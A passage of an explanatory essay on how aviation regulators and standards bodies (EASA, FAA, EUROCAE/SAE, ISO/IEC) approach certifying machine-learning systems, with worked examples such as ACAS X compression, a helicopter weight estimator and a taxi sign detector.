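EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) listed reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "Level 3" applications among the additions, but did not mention the bar on levels A and B. EASA's AI Levels 1 to 3 describe how much authority people give the system. EASA treats them as largely independent of levels A to E, which describe how severe a failure could be, so adding Level 3 does not admit learned models to level A.

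The rule against lowering assurance levels may be changing. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the opening chapters, describes a proposed "net safety benefit". An EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant shows that a system makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum. A blog post is weak evidence of a regulator's position, and the proposal may change after consultation. As of September 2026, the March 2024 paper was still EASA's latest final issue, and its limits still applied as guidance.

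Binding rules are further off. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed AI regulation and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

The committee had aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. The page does not mention the level C cap, so Draft 7 is the latest version for which the committee has publicly described the cap. The committee's stated plan for a second issue was to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and did not mention higher levels.

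### What exclusion costs

Banning a machine learning system also harms people if the system would have prevented accidents. EASA accepts that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not, but maintains that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

The safety benefit of a learned system is hard to establish for the same reason that its risk is. Suppose that one kind of accident happens once in ten million flights and that a learned system would prevent eight in ten such accidents. It would save eight aircraft in every hundred million flights, which is a gain only if it causes fewer than eight new accidents in those flights. Showing that from trouble-free flying alone would take nearly forty million flights. People who argue that excluding machine learning causes avoidable deaths therefore need much of the evidence whose absence led to the exclusion.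 Their case is stronger where a wrong output does little harm, as with advice that a crew can easily check and ignore, but such functions usually get a low assurance level, so the ban does not apply to them.

Collision avoidance is a harder case for the exclusion rule. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots or drones how to manoeuvre away from another aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a table for horizontal manoeuvres, reduced by a factor of about 180, exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong, and wrong advice could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

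Christensen and colleagues correct the network's errors in two simplified, open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. They run the network on every entry in the full table and copy each entry it gets wrong into a small correction table. In operation, the software looks in the correction table first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there. They call the combination a safety net. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 units and reproduced at least 97 per cent of the data. With its correction table, the horizontal system took up nearly a thousand times less space than the original, and the vertical system more than ten times less.

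Nobody can interpret these networks either, yet the combination agrees with its specification at every point in the table. A rule based only on criticality treats it the same as a pedestrian detector, which seems too coarse. But the exception is narrow because it depends on the table being a complete specification, and nobody has one for detecting pedestrians or runways. The check also covers only grid points, and real aircraft fly between them. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study that proved agreement over whole regions, but only with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The full ACAS X tables are up to ten thousand times larger than the ones they compressed.

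### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would restrict machine learning by type of model. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* is about courts, medicine and lending, but its reasoning also applies to certification. An explanation produced after the fact is in effect a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It cannot match the original everywhere, because then people could use it in place of the original. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, a reader does not know which case, and so cannot trust the explanation or use it as a reason to trust the original.

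Rudin also argues that people often accept this problem without gaining accuracy. When each input already means something, such as an age or a speed, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. She reasons that a dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple. In one of her examples, three rules using age, sex and number of previous offences predict whether a defendant will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that draws on far more information. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A certifier who insists on tracing would have to go further and refuse the black box even when it performs better.

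A small invented example shows what certifiers would gain. A manufacturer wants to warn crews when a landing is likely to run off the end of the runway, and writes four requirements:

- **R1:** warn when excess speed makes an overrun likely.
- **R2:** warn when a tailwind and a wet runway together make one likely.
- **R3:** warn when the aeroplane crosses the start of the runway too high to stop in time.
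- **R4:** otherwise, stay silent.

The requirements give no numbers. A training algorithm finds those in records of past landings and produces a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that end in an answer. It has five paths:

| Path through the tree | Output | Traces to |
|---|---|---|
| Over 14 knots too fast | Warn | R1 |
| Not too fast, tailwind over 8 knots, runway wet | Warn | R2 |
| Not too fast, tailwind over 8 knots, runway dry | Silent | R4 |
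| Not too fast, tailwind 8 knots or less, cabin below 19 degrees | Warn | Nothing |
| Not too fast, tailwind 8 knots or less, cabin 19 degrees or above | Silent | R4 |

A reviewer who traces the rules up to the requirements finds that no requirement mentions cabin temperature. Perhaps most of the overruns in the records came from one airline that kept its cabins cool. This is the same kind of fault as a pedestrian detector relying on zebra stripes, but here anyone can see it. Tracing down from the requirements, the reviewer finds that R3 has no rule beneath it, because the tree doesn't use height. The figures of 14 and 8 knots came from the data, so the developers can declare them as derived requirements and pass them to the safety assessors. Structural coverage also works again, since five tests, one for each path, cover both answers to every question.

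A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, allows a looser version of this review. Engineers would expect more tailwind to raise the risk score, so a negative weight on tailwind would need explaining. But if tailwinds and wet runways tend to occur together in the records, training can shift weight from one to the other without much loss of accuracy, so a single weight is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

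### Images and size

The example works because speed and tailwind are meaningful numbers. A decision tree trained on camera images would test things like whether pixel 40,212 is brighter than 117. Anyone can read that rule, but it can't be traced to a requirement. Simple, readable models like this also tend to perform much worse than neural networks on images, which is where engineers most want to use machine learning.

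Rudin argues that interpretable models can handle images too. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored parts of training pictures, so the reason for its answer is a visible resemblance, such as one between two beaks. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 per cent lower than that of the ordinary networks it was built on. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues replied in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that parts the network scores as similar may not look similar to people. Changes as slight as image compression could alter which parts it matched. A certifier could see that the network had matched two beaks but not why it scored them as similar, so part of the model remains untraceable, though a smaller part than before.

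The stricter reply is to accept the loss and not give a learned model sole charge of detecting pedestrians if no readable model can do it well enough. EASA's guidance is less strict. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, a more interpretable design is one way to provide explainability, and EASA expects additional safety measures where full insight is not possible.

Even when a model's inputs are meaningful, its readability depends on its size. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions in a row can have more than a million endpoints. The ACAS X table is an extreme case because no person could review all its entries, even though each one is clear.

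Rudin's remedy is to make size part of the training, by minimising

share of examples wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects more than one example in a hundred. That keeps the model short, but it creates a problem that matters more in aviation than in a courtroom. If one landing in 500 crosses the runway's start too high, a rule for that hazard can correct at most 0.2 per cent of the examples, and the algorithm leaves it out. The gap under R3 could have arisen in just this way. Developers can give dangerous cases extra weight in training or write the missing rule by hand, provided that somebody has thought of the hazard. Tracing downwards from R3 would at least expose the omission.

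### Sorting technologies by whether the standards fit

The general standards bodies ISO and IEC combined the two restrictions in ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report published in January 2024. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Developers can build and review a Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. The landing tree, once corrected, would be a reasonable candidate for this class. Existing standards do not fully cover Class II, but developers can identify the properties the technology needs and find methods to achieve them. They cannot do this for Class III.

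A second scale classifies systems by how they use the technology. At one end, the AI takes part in the safety function while the system runs. Further along, engineers use it only as a development tool, and at the far end the design isolates it so that it cannot affect safety. The report offers no adequate way to reduce the risk of a Class III technology unless the design isolates it. The report therefore excludes some technologies, as EASA does, but it bases the exclusion on the lack of usable methods as well as the severity of a failure.

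Most of the argument over neural networks is about whether they belong in Class II or Class III. The ACAS X compression looks like Class II, since its developers can state and check the property they need, which is agreement with the table. For a pedestrian detector, engineers can name properties such as accuracy and robustness, but they disagree about whether any available method establishes them well enough.

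The technical report can only provide information, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can set requirements. In workshop slides from June 2026, ELISA (2026), an open-source project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed the specification as a draft and highlighted an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Car makers have had their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, since 2024. Until the general specification is published, developers of industrial control systems have a definition of Class II but no agreed requirements for it.

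## Tracing requirements to data and training instead of code

Aviation has gone further than other industries in drafting requirements for neural networks. EASA and the joint SAE International/EUROCAE committee both accept that nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. They propose linking requirements to the data and training that produced the weights, then linking the finished model to its code in the usual way. EASA calls the first step learning assurance, meaning planned actions that give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process.

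*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their own weight, so operators use a deliberately pessimistic sum of the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings and help maintainers judge how much life a mechanical part has left. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, used records from Airbus's in-service fleet. The network's input is 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each read 25 times at half-second intervals. The team assumes that the safety assessment assigns the function level C, the highest level that the draft standard covers.

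### From a V to a W

Engineers usually draw a development project as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests run up the right, each opposite the requirements it checks. In a joint project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing autonomous flight software, added a second V for learning, making the drawing a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the follow-up project, which worked out the steps the first had left open.

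The outer strokes of the W represent conventional development. Between them, developers work from the data to training, verify the trained model, implement it, and verify it on the aircraft's computer. Each step leaves a record that links to an earlier one.

| Step | What developers record | What the record links to |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent requirements | Accuracy, safety, permitted inputs, interfaces | System requirements |
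| Data requirements | Sources, labelling rules, accuracy, conditions to cover | Constituent requirements and operational design domain |
| Datasets | Training, validation and test sets | Data requirements |
| Training | Type of model, settings, final parameters | Training and validation sets |
| Verification of the trained model | Scores on the test set | Constituent requirements |
| ML model description | Every operation and every parameter value | Trained model |
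| Implementation | Code and a parameter file | ML model description |
| Integration | Results on the aircraft's computer | ML model description and constituent requirements |

### Requirements about averages

The first row of the table already departs from DO-178C. In the landing-gear example, a tester could enter an altitude of 499 feet and know that the warning must come on. Valot and colleagues say they cannot specify an expected output for a given input, because no known formula connects the flight parameters to the weight. They specify statistics over many take-offs instead.

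One is the mean absolute error, MAE = (1/n) Σ|yᵢ − ŷᵢ|, where yᵢ is the true weight at take-off i, ŷᵢ is the estimate and n is the number of take-offs. Another is R², the share of the variation in true weights that the estimates account for. The main requirements and results are these:

| Requirement | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error on the test set | Under 3% of maximum take-off weight | 1.9% |
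| R² on the test set | Over 80% | 84.9% |
| Mean absolute error for all take-offs in the domain, with 99% confidence | Under 3.15% | Under 2% |
| R² for all take-offs in the domain, with 99% confidence | Over 76% | Over 82.8% |
| Change in output when every input moves by the smallest possible step | Under 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Met in two number formats |
| Values inside the network stay within their specified ranges | For all permitted inputs | Shown by calculation |

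For the two rows on confidence, the team drew 10,000 random resamples from the test-set errors and measured how much the statistics varied. This accounts for random sampling variation among take-offs like those in the test set, but it doesn't cover kinds of take-off missing from the fleet records.

The last two requirements look more conventional because they apply to every permitted input. To check the internal ranges, the team carried whole intervals of inputs through the network and bounded every intermediate result, so the check covers inputs that nobody tried. To check the effect of a smallest step, it ran samples and calculated a 99 per cent confidence bound, which is weaker evidence than the requirement calls for.

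### Turning the missing definition into data requirements

Developers next describe the conditions in which the model has to work. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the ML constituent. It asks developers to trace each parameter of the constituent's domain to the corresponding system parameter, where one exists. Some parameters appear only at the constituent level, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera. The constituent's domain may also be narrower than the system's, for example if the model performs badly in weather that the aircraft still has to fly in.

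For the weight estimator, the domain is a range for each of the 14 parameters. The team may narrow a range where the fleet records are sparse or the model performs poorly, so it added a requirement that the software mark its output as invalid whenever an input falls outside the domain. This is a derived requirement because it does not come from any system requirement, like the averaging of altitude readings in the landing-gear example. EASA treats derived requirements as DO-178C does. It acknowledges that requirements arising during data preparation, training and implementation may not always trace to higher-level requirements, and it requires developers to pass derived requirements to the safety assessors.

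The data requirements come closest to replacing the definition that nobody could write. They cover the data's origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness and representativeness. A team building a pedestrian detector, for example, would have to write and review labelling rules, and a reviewer could notice that the rules leave out people in wheelchairs.

Completeness is much harder to check than labelling. One method that EASA describes divides the domain into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and counts the examples in each. Splitting each of the estimator's 14 parameters into just "low" and "high" gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 boxes. The test set has 2,110 take-offs, so at least 14,274 boxes would be empty. Many of those combinations can't occur in flight, but someone has to decide which ones. Drawing on a European research project, EASA accepts that developers must assess completeness case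 by case, usually with extensive expert judgement.

Developers then divide the data into three sets. They fit the parameters to the training set, use the validation set to compare candidate models during development, and keep the test set for the final scores. Cima and colleagues warn that even scoring several finished models on the test set needs careful control, because picking the model with the best score lets the test set influence the choice. EASA may relax the separation for less critical functions by allowing some data to appear in both the test set and the other sets. This reduces the amount of data needed but makes the test scores harder to trust.

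Training can be traced only to data. Developers record the type of model, the settings and the computers they used, but the training algorithm sets the parameters, and there is no record of why one of them is 0.31 and not 0.29. The model is linked to the requirements only afterwards, by its passing scores on the test set.

### The ML model description as a low-level requirement

Once the developers have frozen the model, conventional tracing becomes possible again. They record the trained model exactly in an ML model description, which others use to build and check the software or hardware. The description leaves out everything that matters only for training.

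The weight estimator is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type that works through a series of readings in order and carries some information from each step to the next. One line of its description is

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t−1} + B_f)

where x_t holds the 14 readings at time t, h_{t−1} is what the network carried over from the previous step, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and W_f, R_f and B_f are trained parameters. A programmer who has this equation and the parameter values can write the code without further information, which is the definition of a low-level requirement. A reviewer can check that each line of code performs an operation in the description, and can object to any line that does not.

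Valot and colleagues divide the description into an algorithm and its parameters. They model the algorithm in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software. Because Scade's code generator is qualified, they do not need to run low-level tests on the code it produces. The parameters go into a separate file, which DO-178C calls a parameter data item. Such data change what the software does without changing its executable code. The software checks the file against a stored checksum at start-up. Engineers can later retrain the model and replace the file without producing new evidence for the code, as long as the new parameters stay within limits on their overall size.

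The requirement on internal ranges led to a design change. The original network used the ReLU function, which has no upper limit, so nobody could guarantee that intermediate values would fit the computer's number format. The team replaced both ReLU and σ with a function that clips values to the range 0 to 1. An auditor can trace this clipping to a written requirement, unlike the weights. After the change, however, the implementation no longer computed the function in the original description. Valot and colleagues note that accuracy may then fall below its threshold, in which case developers have to train the model further. They also have to update the description to match the model that the code now implements.

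An ordinary development without an ML model description has a traceability gap between the requirements and the weights in the code. Adding a description makes the code and weights easy to trace upwards, but leaves a gap between the description and the constituent requirements.

### What counts as the same behaviour

All the accuracy results come from running the trained model on a powerful computer, but the aircraft carries a translation of that model. To use those results, developers must show that the translation behaves the same way. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) defines this in terms of the requirements. The installed model preserves the trained model's behaviour if it implements the description and still meets every accuracy threshold that the trained model met, even if individual outputs differ slightly.

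The definition lets engineers calculate how much difference they can tolerate. Suppose the trained model's mean absolute error is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07. If no output of the installed model differs from the trained model's by more than ε, the mean error can grow by at most ε, so an ε of up to 0.017 keeps it within the limit. The team repeats the calculation for every statistic and uses the smallest result. In an earlier version of the weight estimator, the smallest result was 0.008, for R².

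That margin is too large. The formula for R² uses the model's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. But a change of number format can push overestimates further up and underestimates further down, and then the effects don't cancel. If the formula used the average size of the errors instead, the margin would shrink from 0.008 to about 0.003. The main result still holds under the smaller margin, because with ordinary 32-bit numbers, the code on the aviation processor never differed from the trained model by more than 0.0000007 on the test inputs. A 16-bit floating-point version, with a largest difference of 0.003, passed under the published margin but would be borderline under the smaller one. Three coarser formats failed under both margins.

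The 2025 paper also distinguishes four levels of detail at which a description can fix the calculation:

- **Mathematics:** the equations alone, as if numbers had unlimited precision.
- **Number format:** the same equations with, say, 32-bit numbers, and a rule for results too large to store.
- **Order of operations:** every addition and multiplication in sequence, since rounding makes the order matter.
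- **Execution:** which parts of the processor do the work and how they round, so that the outputs match exactly.

ONNX, the widely used file format in which the team exported its descriptions, does not meet even the second level. It does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number format, and its definitions of some operations lack important details. A working group is drafting a stricter version for safety-related use. The team always had to alter an exported file before a code generator would accept it, and neither open-source generator could handle the LSTM, so engineers modelled that part by hand. Each of these changes could introduce a difference between the description and the trained model.

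For the 2026 estimator, the team dropped the margin and required identical outputs. Eight of the nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format achieved this on the test set. The ninth failed because its compiler merged multiplications and additions into single instructions, which round once instead of twice. A stricter compiler setting fixed this. Aviation has long relied on this kind of evidence, and it is strong, but like the earlier results it covers only the inputs in the test set. Valot and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that test-set inputs may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation, since the inputs that expose rounding errors need not resemble typical flights.

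### The explanations EASA still wants

Systems developed under learning assurance still need explanation. EASA's explainability objectives for developers, certifiers and investigators include monitoring whether inputs stay within the design domain, monitoring performance, and recording data in service. The recordings support the continuing safety assessment and any accident investigation. Much of what EASA classifies as explainability is therefore evidence about what the system did and under which conditions.

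In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA describes explainability as information about a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. Providing this information does not require explaining what each weight does. EASA's second joint project with Daedalean gave explanation methods a supporting role from the start. According to Cima and colleagues, its aim was to find which gaps in learning assurance such methods could fill, "if any".

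When developers cannot get enough insight into a model, a separate block of EASA's guidance, on safety risk mitigation, calls for added protection against the remaining risk, such as an independent monitor. For the weight estimator, checking each parameter against its range will not catch an unfamiliar combination of permitted values, so the system design includes a second learned model to detect unusual inputs. But that model learns without labelled examples, which Valot and colleagues note is currently outside the scope of ED-324, so the standard would cover the estimator but not the model that monitors its inputs.

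### Status in December 2026

Neither the European rule nor the industry standard is final. EASA published its first proposed AI regulation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and EASA presents it as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, that organisations will have to trace their data, keep their datasets independent and represent the real operating conditions. The proposal would not allow models to keep learning in service. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan found that EASA's replies were still outstanding in September. EASA had planned to issue the second proposal in 2026.

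The standard is nearer to completion. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called it a "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval", but the current title uses "Development and Assurance considerations". EUROCAE plans to publish the supporting information and use cases in mid-2027, so the first developers to apply the standard may not have official worked examples.

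### What an investigator could find

Suppose a helicopter with a maximum weight of 10,000 kilograms takes off, and the software underestimates its weight by 3,000 kilograms. An investigator can use the new trace to rule out many causes. The checksum shows whether the parameter file was intact, and the replication tests show whether the installed code matched the trained model on the test inputs. The recorded data show whether every input was in range. The dataset's records show whether the model was trained on similar take-offs. If it wasn't, that gap in the training data is a probable cause.

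If the model had learned from plenty of similar take-offs, the investigation stops there, with every document in order but the estimate still wrong. In the landing-gear example, the trace led to an averaging routine and the name of its reviewer. Here it leads to a dataset and a training run, from which the investigator can learn where the behaviour came from but not why the model failed on this flight.

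The requirements do not rule out such an error either. An estimator that was wrong by 100 kilograms on 999 take-offs and by 3,000 on the thousandth would have a mean error of about 103 kilograms, within the 300 allowed. It would also pass on R² if the true weights had a standard deviation of more than about 310 kilograms. Real errors varied widely in the 2025 version, where the largest among 4,288 samples was 0.55, ten times the average. The designers had set a limit of 1.0 on the largest error, but that limit would exclude nothing on the 2026 version's scale, where 0 is the empty weight and 1 the maximum. The 2026 requirements set no limit on the largest error.

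Unintended behaviour, like the pedestrian detector's reliance on zebra stripes, can also pass through the whole process, because no step in the W exposes it. If most heavy take-offs in the fleet records happened near sea level, the model might learn to treat low altitude as a sign of a heavy load. A requirement that the data include heavy take-offs at all altitudes could prevent this, but only if someone had thought of the problem.

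The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, similarly told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also said that AI should meet the same certification standards as any other system. Fully tracing a learned model to its data would address the association's concern about inputs but not its concern about processing.

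Valot and colleagues call their estimator a virtual sensor, which describes its job fairly. Engineers have always specified sensors by their accuracy, so defenders of learning assurance can argue that the estimator should be compared with a sensor instead of code. However, a specification for a physical sensor normally states a maximum error, and engineers know from physics what makes the sensor drift, so they know which conditions to test. The estimator's team has an average error and no comparable theory of when the model will go wrong.

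EASA gives a different answer and concedes more. Its 2026 paper accepts that requirements passed down from level to level may not fully describe a learned model, and says that the model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process. On this view, developers document data and training for this reason, and they also need evidence from robustness tests, monitoring in service and control of later changes. EASA does not claim that tracing a requirement to a dataset proves that the model meets it in every case.

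The committee's August 2025 slides are less consistent. In them, SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That is true of the step from the ML model description to the code, where a build either reproduces the trained model's outputs or does not. But for the step from the requirements to the model, they describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which makes the measurements, rather than the trace, the main evidence that the model is safe.

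## Judging the trained model by its measured behaviour

If a model's test results are the main evidence that it is safe, a certifier could focus more on those results and less on how the developers produced the model. The FAA tends towards this approach. It has already agreed with one manufacturer on how to certify a neural network, though for a function in which a mistake does little harm.

### Why the FAA wants evidence about the product

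The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) agrees with EASA that training breaks the links between levels of requirements. It also says that only a learned system's inputs and outputs can explain its internal dynamics. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks would dispute that, but anyone who accepts it has little choice except to judge a model by its behaviour.

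American rules don't rule out judging a trained model by its measured behaviour. They require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, and the FAA expects them to be adequate for learned models that stay fixed in service. The FAA has difficulty applying more detailed guidance, such as DO-178C, which assumes traceability. It doubts that one type of evidence will suit every application, so it uses documents called issue papers to decide what evidence each project needs.

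According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model on the aircraft. The helicopter weight estimator shows why a regulator might worry, since it could be wrong by 3,000 kilograms even with every process document in order. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, Pham (2025), the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, makes the developers of the training software responsible for learning assurance and the developers of the model responsible for its functionality and behaviour. Under that division, the model's developers are still responsible if it behaves badly after a sound training process.

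Defenders of process evidence rightly reply that a test score means little unless the test data stayed separate from the training data, the labels were right, and the version on the aircraft is the one that passed. These are facts about how people worked, so the FAA needs some process evidence too. Its dispute with the committee is about how much weight to give that evidence.

### Six things to measure

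At technical meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them. The definitions below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work in industry. The weight estimator's developers did not use this list, but much of their evidence fits it.

| Characteristic | What it means | Nearest evidence for the weight estimator |
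|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Error on the take-offs used for training |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Estimates within the permitted ranges; a warning flag outside them |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Mean error of 1.9% of maximum weight on the test set |
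| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | 99% confidence that the mean error is under 2% |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A change under 0.001 for the smallest step in every input |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Fleet records compared with the range of each parameter |

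A developer who followed ED-324 would thus produce much of what the FAA wants. However, the FAA defines unintended behaviour differently from normal aviation usage. Behaviour is normally unintended if no requirement specifies it, but under the FAA's definition it is unintended only if the input lies outside the design domain. Suppose a pedestrian detector relies on zebra stripes and misses someone who crosses elsewhere. If the domain includes such crossings, the FAA's definition makes this an ordinary error, counted in the average. Under the older definition, the reliance on stripes would itself be a fault, even before the detector missed anyone. Cofer (2023), in slides for Collins Aerospace, called traceability objectives "irrelevant" for learned models but still asked how to show that training had introduced no unintended behaviour. The six measurements do not show this under the older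 definition.

Unlike the other measures, data completeness describes the data and not the deployed model. It also depends on how engineers define the boundary of the domain. *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a conference talk, criticises the common practice of taking the range of each input separately and allowing every combination. Sensor readings are often correlated. For example, air is usually colder at high altitudes, but separate ranges would allow arctic temperatures at sea level in the tropics. The talk proposes using a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data points. This excludes many impossible combinations, but it can also exclude rare, real conditions missing from the data.

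### The network that recommends a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics supplier, took a neural network through the FAA's process. The network performs a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitudes for a flight. Conventional software can do this with a computationally intensive algorithm, which Collins replaced with the compact network. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told a panel the function was not a new capability and the aim was to test the certification path. Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

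The function is only level D because it makes recommendations that the pilot can choose whether to follow. Collins and the FAA could therefore work out what evidence a learned model needs without exposing flights to much risk.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe three parts to the submission. The first covered the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate. The second described the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings. The third gave test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's other criteria. The FAA and Collins agreed that this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders (TSOs), the FAA's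 minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands on the network even though it was only one part of a larger product.

The case shows that an applicant can get a neural network through existing American rules. It is much weaker evidence that measured behaviour can replace tracing. DO-178C does not require code-level tracing at level D, so there was little tracing to replace. Collins can also use the existing algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input, which the makers of a pedestrian detector cannot do. And a third of the submission was about data and training, so the FAA did not judge the network by its outputs alone. Ford nevertheless draws the general lesson that Collins verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology implements it, but the case supports this only for advice that a pilot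 can ignore.

An approved issue paper settles a means of compliance, but it does not mean that a product is in service. AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture* describes an FAA authorisation for equipment that combines cameras, sensors and machine learning for tasks such as detecting obstacles. A TSO authorisation shows that equipment meets a minimum performance standard, but it does not by itself mean that the FAA has accepted a method for assuring the learned functions.

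The FAA was still publishing research on the most critical functions in 2026. Its June report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently. In July, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) published a study of a level A system for lining an aircraft up with a runway. They base their argument on the Overarching Properties of intent, correctness and innocuity, so even this FAA-sponsored approach requires more than good measurements.

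### From a hazard to a miss rate

The six characteristics define what an applicant should measure but not how good the results must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the required performance from the hazard. Its example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. The system uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs in video from a forward-facing camera, and warns the crew when it finds one.

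Aviation normally sets a permitted failure probability for hardware but not for software. Pai sets one for the network as well. Since a frozen network is deterministic, the chance lies in which images it meets:

probability of failure = Σ Pr(x), summed over every input x that the network gets wrong

The calculation then runs from the aircraft down to a single image.

1. **Hazard.** A faulty alert is a minor failure, because pilots still watch for signs themselves. The permitted rate is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
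2. **Network's share.** The safety analysis allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network misses. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation.
3. **Time available.** The network must detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 more while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which the network examines 12 images.
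4. **Decision rule.** The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore fails after 7 or more misses.
5. **Miss rate.** If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

   P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

   where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. With p = 0.1, P is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. P reaches the limit when p is about 0.124.

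Pai therefore requires the network to miss no more than 10 per cent of images. Pai calculates the number of test images needed from a general bound, n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε². The tolerance ε is 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ, the permitted chance that the measured rate is off by more than ε, is 0.001. With these values, the test needs at least 26,393 independent images.

This gives an assessor a reason for the number, which the process documents lack. It also shows how a modest network can meet a stricter system requirement, since a detector that misses one image in ten can still miss fewer than one sign in 5,000. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though. An earlier study of the same braking system used a different formula and allowed a 19 per cent miss rate with only five detections needed. In Pai's formula, those figures give a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴,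 twice the limit.

The assumption of independence matters most. Twelve pictures taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light, so if the sign is faded or the sun is behind it, the network may well miss it in all 12. In the extreme case, a network detects nine of every ten signs in all their images and never detects the tenth. It still misses only 10 per cent of images, but it fails at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

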